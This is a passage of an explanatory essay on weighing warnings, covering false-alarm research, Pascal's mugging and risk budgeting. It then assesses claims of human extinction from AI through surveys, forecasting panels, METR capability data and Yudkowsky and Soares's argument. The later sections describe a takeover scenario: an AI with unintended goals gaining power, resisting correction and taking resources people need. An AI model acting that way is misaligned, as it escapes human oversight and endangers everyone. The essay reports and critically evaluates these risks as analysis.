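How much forecasting matters depends on what people already know about the threat. By early 2020 people knew, without a forecasting tournament, that the new virus spread from person to person, so Taleb's case for acting early was strong. Physicists disputed whether the collider posed any danger at all, which is a question of probability. Forecasts can also matter before a threat is obvious. Tetlock's group asks what an American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Under the cost-loss rule, that increase would have made every precaution with a threshold between those figures worth taking.

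### Do people stop listening?

Anyone who accepts many false alarms assumes that people will keep responding to warnings. If false alarms halve the number of people who respond, they roughly halve e and double the threshold for the next warning.

The town of Carnation, in Washington State, lies below a dam whose siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. A crew working on the warning system set off the first alarm by accident in July 2020, and residents who tried to flee got stuck in traffic. The mayor later told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site at each alarm and found that "nobody's coming up". None of these alarms came from a real sign of danger, and people may be more forgiving of a wrong forecast that had good reasons behind it.

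Tornado warnings provide much more data, because about three-quarters of American ones are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Other things being equal, areas with a ratio one standard deviation higher had 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. However, casualty figures don't record whether anyone ignored a warning, and areas where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be dangerous for reasons the analysis missed.

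For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or warnings and asked what they had done. They estimated that an extra ten percentage points in a county's false alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that were false, lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%. Yet people hardly seemed to notice the ratio. In most areas more than half of the warnings were false, but 65% of people rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. These ratings did not predict what they did.

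Trainor and colleagues rightly urged caution about their result. Only 11% of the households they tried to interview took part. Everyone interviewed about the same event also had the same county ratio, so the study tested at most 17 different ratios across its 804 responses.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states. The county ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. In the first two surveys, a ratio ten points higher went with odds of acting about 6% higher, with a margin of error, implied by the published figures, from about 3% lower to 15% higher. That range excludes the 18% drop from the telephone interviews, so the surveys were large enough to show a real conflict between the two results.

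Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Perhaps their behaviour led to the belief, because people who have often sheltered for nothing remember more false alarms. But *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in southern Japan, found that people who thought false flood alarms were frequent evacuated less.

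The evidence from hurricanes is more reassuring. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered the coast to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha and then for Hurricane Fran, but both storms hit North Carolina instead. In a 1998 talk, *Crying Wolf: Repeat Response to Hurricane Evacuation Warnings*, Kirstin Dow reported that 42% of the residents interviewed had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. About 76% made the same choice both times, and few of those who planned to stay next time blamed false alarms. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Fran was the stronger storm, which could have hidden some loss of trust, and because one false alarm is only a mild test of trust.

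In a laboratory experiment that Nautilus describes, researchers varied the errors in forecasts for ten seasons, and participants could spend points on protection. Those who often received false alarms spent less than those with accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed bad seasons spent more, even after a "safe" forecast, because they no longer trusted it. So missed alarms also damage trust, and forecasters can't protect their reputations just by staying quiet.

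The studies suggest that false alarms sometimes weaken the response to later warnings, but their findings differ too much to estimate the size of the effect. Explaining warnings may help. In June 2026 hundreds of people in Wellington, New Zealand, left their homes because of a forecast of huge waves, and critics called it an overreaction when the damage was limited. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) point out in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* that one buoy recorded a wave of around 10 metres. They read the research as showing that people generally keep responding if they understand what a warning was based on.

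These studies all concern dangers that either strike or don't within hours or days. Someone who warns about the year 2100 will not have eight false alarms in four years, so the studies are only a rough guide to how the public will treat warnings about distant catastrophes.

### Pascal's mugging

The cost-loss rule can give absurd results when someone invents both the probability and the loss. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $10 and says that refusing will cause harm worth a trillion dollars. The rule says to pay if the chance that this is true exceeds

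10 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000

or one in 100 billion. Few people could honestly claim to be that certain that the stranger is lying. If somebody did, the stranger could add a few zeros to the harm and ask again.

One answer is that the probability should fall as the claimed harm grows. The stranger can turn a trillion into a quadrillion without offering any new evidence, so a listener has no reason to raise the expected loss. Another is that equally baseless stories give reasons not to pay. Paying the stranger might cause the disaster, for example, and nobody has grounds for thinking this less likely than the stranger's story.

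Some people would ignore every probability at or below a certain level, such as one in a million. This rule gives them a reason to refuse the mugger, but it can also lead them to overlook real dangers. If a factory has 10,000 valves, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing an explosion this year, the chance of an explosion is about 1%. A manager who ignored the risk from each valve would overlook the 1% risk to the factory.

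Defenders of loud warnings about small risks can fairly say that Pascal's mugging is not an objection to small probabilities as such. The asteroid's 1.3% came from measurements, and more measurements changed it. Critics can also reasonably ask whether any observation would change the figure in a particular warning. If none would, multiplying it by an enormous loss doesn't make it evidence.

### Precautions with dangers of their own

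The formula counts only what the precaution costs, but a precaution can also do harm. If D is the average harm it causes, the threshold becomes

p > (C + D)/(eL)

In September 2005, weeks after Hurricane Katrina, alarming reports about Hurricane Rita sent more than 3.5 million people onto the roads of southeast Texas within four days, according to Public Health Watch (2026). Traffic was bumper to bumper for miles. If the storm had caught those drivers in their cars, many would have been less safe than in a solid house inland. The 1976 swine flu vaccinations also harmed some people, and the epidemic never came.

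Withholding a warning for fear of how people will react can also be a mistake. During the 2023 wildfires on Maui, Hawaii, officials did not sound the sirens, partly because they feared that residents would head into the hills and into greater danger. They sent alerts to phones instead, and many people never received them.

When both the danger and the precaution could be ruinous, demanding "evidence of no harm" may rule out both acting and not acting. Taleb and his co-authors would deal with a threat early, while it is small and easier to fix, which often keeps D low. That doesn't help once the threat has grown. Tetlock's approach is to estimate the odds of disaster from acting and from not acting, then compare them, but the estimates may be too poor to show which of two rare disasters is more likely.

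### Several warnings, one budget

A precaution can pass the cost-loss test and still be a bad use of money if others would do more good. Suppose a government has 2 billion to spend and hears three warnings, each with a precaution that costs 1 billion:

| Warning | Probability | Loss | Share prevented | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 40% | 10 billion | 90% | 3.6 billion |
| Epidemic | 10% | 50 billion | 50% | 2.5 billion |
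| Solar storm | 1% | 1,000 billion | 50% | 5 billion |

All three precautions save more on average than they cost, and the one against the least likely disaster ranks first. The government should prepare for the solar storm and the flood. But suppose the people warning about the solar storm had exaggerated, and the evidence supported a probability of only 0.3%. The average saving would be 1.5 billion, still more than the precaution costs, but the money should have gone to preparing for the epidemic instead. Exaggerating can therefore do harm even when the cause deserves some money.

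Attention is limited in the same way. American authorities sent more than 84,000 emergency alerts to phones in the system's first ten years, and each agency sets its own threshold for sending them. Someone who turns the alerts off after too many messages about missing persons may miss a tornado warning.

Taleb's argument implies that preventing ruin should come before everything else, because nobody recovers from it to deal with other problems. Tetlock's group replies that preparing for every possible catastrophe "becomes very expensive very fast", so governments have to set priorities based partly on probabilities. Putting ruin first would be enough guidance if only one threat could cause it, but when several could and there isn't enough money to prepare for them all, governments have to judge which is more likely and which precaution would work.

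## The steps applied to an open case: human extinction from AI

Governments now have to divide their money and attention among several dangers, including artificial intelligence. Some people who build AI warn that it could end humanity, while others in the field find this far-fetched. Some versions of the warning are much stronger than others, so showing that one is exaggerated doesn't show that the rest are.

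### Three versions of the warning

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that lowering the risk of human extinction by AI ought to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", with pandemics and nuclear war as its examples. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

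In surveys and expert panels, most estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are a few per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) "using anything remotely based on current techniques".

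| Part | 2023 statement | Surveys and panels | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction | Anything from 50 deaths to extinction | Everyone dies |
| Date | None | Often 2100 | None |
| Probability | None | A few per cent for the worst outcomes | Close to certain |
| Condition | None | Sometimes the pace of AI progress | Someone builds superintelligence with present methods |

The 2023 statement is a demand rather than a forecast, so even complete knowledge of the future would not show whether it was right or wrong. The press release had a stronger headline, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the danger that the signatories had not made.

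Some newer warnings are just as vague. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Readers have to guess what "meaningful" and "very near" mean. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports a more specific warning from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to extinction.

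Yudkowsky and Soares are clearer than most, but their claim is a projection, and people easily lose its condition. The newsletter Understanding AI describes Soares as believing that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, which leaves out the words about present methods. To turn the claim into a forecast, a reader has to multiply:

P(everyone dies this way) = P(someone builds it with present methods) × P(everyone dies if they do)

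A reader who is 98% confident in their argument but sees only a 30% chance that anyone will build such a system with present methods should put the danger at about 29%. The two authors want governments to halt the research worldwide, so they evidently think people can still stop such a system from being built.

### How wording moves the survey figures

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. For the 2023 survey it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in leading venues, and 2,778 replied, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. It gave different versions of the extinction question to randomly chosen groups:

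| What AI Impacts asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task | 5% | 9.0% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median answer doubled when the question named loss of control, as it had in 2022. The last question covers a wider range of outcomes and assumes that very capable AI exists, so its answers should, if anything, be the highest. But they have the lowest mean, probably because people had to divide 100% between good and bad outcomes. A journalist could also truthfully report the first row as either "one in twenty" (the median)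 or "about one in six" (the mean).

The question also covered "disempowerment", and AI Impacts concedes that it doesn't know how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Reporting the result as "a 5% chance of human extinction" therefore overstates the severity of what the researchers were asked about.

Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to answer the survey. AI Impacts checked the answers of respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. This is good evidence against the suspicion, but it also makes the 5% look less like expert knowledge, since people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else.

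Members of the public gave far lower figures when they answered in odds. AI Impacts doubts that the researchers in its own survey had such tiny probabilities in mind, because a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to give a whole percentage would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show what the same researchers would have said if asked for odds.

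The most recent panel figures separate the conditions better. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute behind the 2022 forecasting tournament asked its panel about two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave these probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

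| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Each column gives the risk in one possible world, so an overall forecast also requires the probability of each world. The event is a catastrophe that most of humanity would survive, not extinction. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts thought extinction was about a quarter as likely as a catastrophe on this scale. If the same ratio held for the new panel, its figures for extinction by 2100 would be roughly 0.5% and 2.5%.

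The same experts gave a much higher probability, 62%, to a lesser harm: AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) reports a study of 272 experts that also used a broad definition, in which a "catastrophic" outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. These experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10% likely to reach that level if nobody acts over the next five years. With practical precautions, the number fell to five (University of Queensland, 2026). Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so these results are little evidence of how likely human extinction is.

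### Mammoths and other precedents

No technology has caused human extinction, so there is no direct base rate. For the milder event, Steinhardt's count of past disasters suggests a 7 to 14% chance that something will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The panel estimated a 15% chance from all causes if AI progress is rapid. That is close to the historical figure, although the panel's members attribute about two-thirds of the danger to AI. They may think that older dangers such as famine have receded, or they may be counting some older dangers as dangers from AI. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything, including war and disease, that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it.

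People who expect extinction often compare humanity with the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. This is the reference class most favourable to Yudkowsky and Soares, but it does not support near-certainty, because many of the larger species survived, especially in southern Africa. A superintelligence might have a much greater advantage over people than people had over mammoths, but then the extinction rate among those mammals could not be used to estimate the risk to humans.

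Yudkowsky and Soares base their warning mainly on how AI is made. Engineers do not write an AI's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what goals it would pursue in a situation unlike its training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence made this way would have goals unrelated to human welfare, and that it would take the resources people need to live without anyone being able to stop it. They add that engineers in other fields learn from failures, but that the first serious failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

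Suppose a reader breaks this into three steps: the system acquires unintended goals, those goals conflict with human survival, and nobody corrects or stops it in time. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of disaster is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

To reach 95%, each step would need a probability above 98%. Yudkowsky and Soares would object to this framing because they think survival requires several things to go right. But if survival needs three successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.51, or 49%. Both calculations give about one in two, and near-certainty requires inputs that nobody has measured. With CFCs, by contrast, chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory before anyone found an ozone hole.

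### Trains, electricity and the charge of crying wolf

At a business conference, Sarah Guo, who runs a venture capital firm, dismissed the danger, arguing that "everything from trains to electricity was considered the end of the world". If experts had seriously predicted extinction from a dozen earlier technologies, those failed predictions would be a reason to doubt this one.

A writer who shares the worry about AI searched informally and found no such predictions about trains or electricity. The fears people had were of local harm. Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad. New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires, with good reason, after a series of fatal accidents that included a lineman's death in public view in 1889.

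The Large Hadron Collider is a closer match, because some people did think it would destroy the Earth, and one of them sued to stop it in 2008. But physicists had examined the risk and were confident that the collider was safe. During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether an explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and their calculations showed that it could not. With AI, many specialists are worried, and nobody has a comparable calculation that rules the danger out.

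Guo's comparison therefore fails, but the search proves little beyond that. It covered only a handful of technologies, and the writer wanted to answer the critics. Experts were calm about trains, but that doesn't show that worried experts are right about AI.

The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose raised a different version of the complaint, that people discount the warnings because AI "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Those releases would show that the warnings were wrong only if someone had predicted that those systems would end the world. Hinton, for instance, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so even his forecast of its arrival can't be called wrong until 2043.

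The same writer asked on social media for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and received none that qualified. This is weak evidence, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were sympathetic. The replies did include demands that now look too strict. In 2023 the nonprofit The Future Society proposed tight controls on a class of models so broad that it included one Meta had already publicly released. A call for caution isn't a prediction, but people may remember it as one if no harm follows. To their credit, the writer set a deadline, saying that the charge of crying wolf will be fair if no AI able to disempower humanity appears within about ten years.

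### Forecasts of AI that were too slow

Forecasters have a clearer record on how fast AI improves, and most of them expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best AI system would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math, by the end of 2026, and most of the forecasting panel expected less. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

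Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate, though formal validation could take several years. He also reports that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

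These misses, like those in the 2022 tournament, are not independent of each other, and Todd chose which forecasts to examine. But most of the forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Someone can be right about how fast AI advances and still be wrong about how dangerous it is. The company leaders who judged the pace best include signatories of the 2023 statement, but also people who expect to keep the technology under control. Still, the argument that extinction is unlikely mainly because powerful AI is many decades away is now much weaker.

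### Why speed supports only one link

Measurements of AI systems support the same conclusion about pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Their main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held for two more years, the horizon would be

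27 × 2^(24/3.6) ≈ 2,700 hours

or more than a working year. This is a projection from a trend, mostly in software, where a computer can check the answers. Results were weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

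AI could also speed up its own development. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises another METR study as finding that capabilities now advance about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, whose research METR was studying, removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Mowshowitz adds that AI soon taking over its own improvement is "likely to cause everyone to die". METR's measurements of speed can't support that prediction, which needs a separate argument.

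The whole argument has at least four links. AI becomes far more capable than people, it acts on goals its makers did not intend, people fail to correct or stop it, and the result is extinction instead of some lesser disaster. Suppose a reader gives these links 50%, 50%, 40% and 30%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The total is 3%. If rapid progress then persuades the reader to raise the first link to 95%, the total becomes

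0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.057

or just under 6%. Evidence about speed can't even double this reader's estimate unless it also changes the other links. It may well change them a little, because faster progress leaves governments and engineers less time to respond. Members of the forecasting panel gave this reason for their higher figures, but even in the rapid world their median for a catastrophe was 10%, a long way from near-certainty.

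Even the step from capable AI to rapid acceleration is open to question, and METR (2025) asked 18 forecasters about it separately. They estimated how likely progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers at AI research by 2027.

There is less evidence about the later links. AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 which of 11 traits at least some leading AI systems would have in 2043. The median researcher rated only one trait as less likely than not: taking actions to gain power, the trait the extinction argument depends on most. Those answers are three-year-old opinions, not measurements of how AI systems behave, so they weaken the argument only slightly.

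A serious AI accident would be ambiguous evidence about the risk of extinction. From the panel's figures, experts see roughly a 16% chance that AI will cause 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2031. Such an event could show that people had lost control of a system, but it could also lead governments to impose protections that make a larger disaster less likely, as some panel members expect. To use an accident as a test, both sides would have to say beforehand what kind would change their minds. The sceptics and worriers who tried this in 2023 found few possible events by 2030 that would narrow their disagreement.

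### Acting without a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, think governments should not use these probabilities at all. In a 2024 essay, they considered three ways to estimate a risk. Past frequencies don't help, because nothing comparable has happened. A tested theory would help, as it does for an asteroid's orbit, but nobody has one for superintelligence. That leaves personal judgement, but without a record of similar events, we can't tell whose judgement to trust.

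Their criticism of the numbers is strong, and the survey results support it, since a small change in a question's wording can double the answer. The same criticism applies to reassuring numbers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and the expectation of a sudden leap to superhuman AI, so a reader can't settle the matter by averaging the two.

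AI Impacts replies that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush or regulate a technology rests on a guess about its harms and benefits. The cost-loss rule makes that guess explicit. Suppose a government turns down a precaution that costs 1 billion and would reduce a loss of 10,000 billion by a tenth. If it is weighing only costs and losses, it is acting as though the chance of that loss were below 0.1%.

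Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that some policies make sense across the whole disputed range. Better security for AI systems and prompt reporting of accidents would prevent enough ordinary harm to be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were zero. A worldwide halt to AI research is different, because its downsides would be enormous and its main benefit depends on the disputed probability. AI Impacts itself calls the survey figures rough estimates and recommends more dedicated analysis over acting on the exact numbers. The two sides disagree most about drastic measures such as a halt, and less than they seem to about modest precautions.

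### A grade for each version

The 2023 statement is alarming but not alarmist. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were much less worried than the experts, thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. That comparison is enough to justify the word "alongside". It doesn't show that the two dangers deserve equal money, because governments also prepare for nuclear war because it could kill many millions of people without ending humanity. The press release exaggerated the statement by turning a call for priority into a claim about scale. The statement's own weakness is that it gives no probability, date or policy that could turn out to be wrong.

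The surveys and panels show that concern is common among people who know the technology, and that their answers depend on conditions. They support the view that the risk is too large to ignore, perhaps between a few in a thousand and 10%, but they do not support any exact figure within that range. Most of the exaggeration comes afterwards, when someone quotes "5%" without "disempowerment", or presents the death of a tenth of humanity as extinction. Guo's dismissal similarly understates the danger, treating it as negligible because of a historical pattern that the search did not find.

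Yudkowsky and Soares state their condition plainly, and they describe a real gap in what engineers know about the systems they train. But their warning is alarmist in its certainty, because the later parts of their argument rest on reasoning that nobody has been able to test on a superintelligence. They could still turn out to be right. Rejecting their near-certainty also doesn't rule out their policy, since a halt might be justified at a much lower probability of extinction if it worked and did little harm.

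Three questions remain open: whether present methods can produce a superintelligence, whether its goals would be dangerous, and whether people would notice in time to correct them. Longer time horizons and solved mathematics problems bear mainly on the first. Evidence on the other two would have to come from how increasingly capable systems behave when they have a chance to resist correction, and from whether the methods that control today's models still work on stronger ones.
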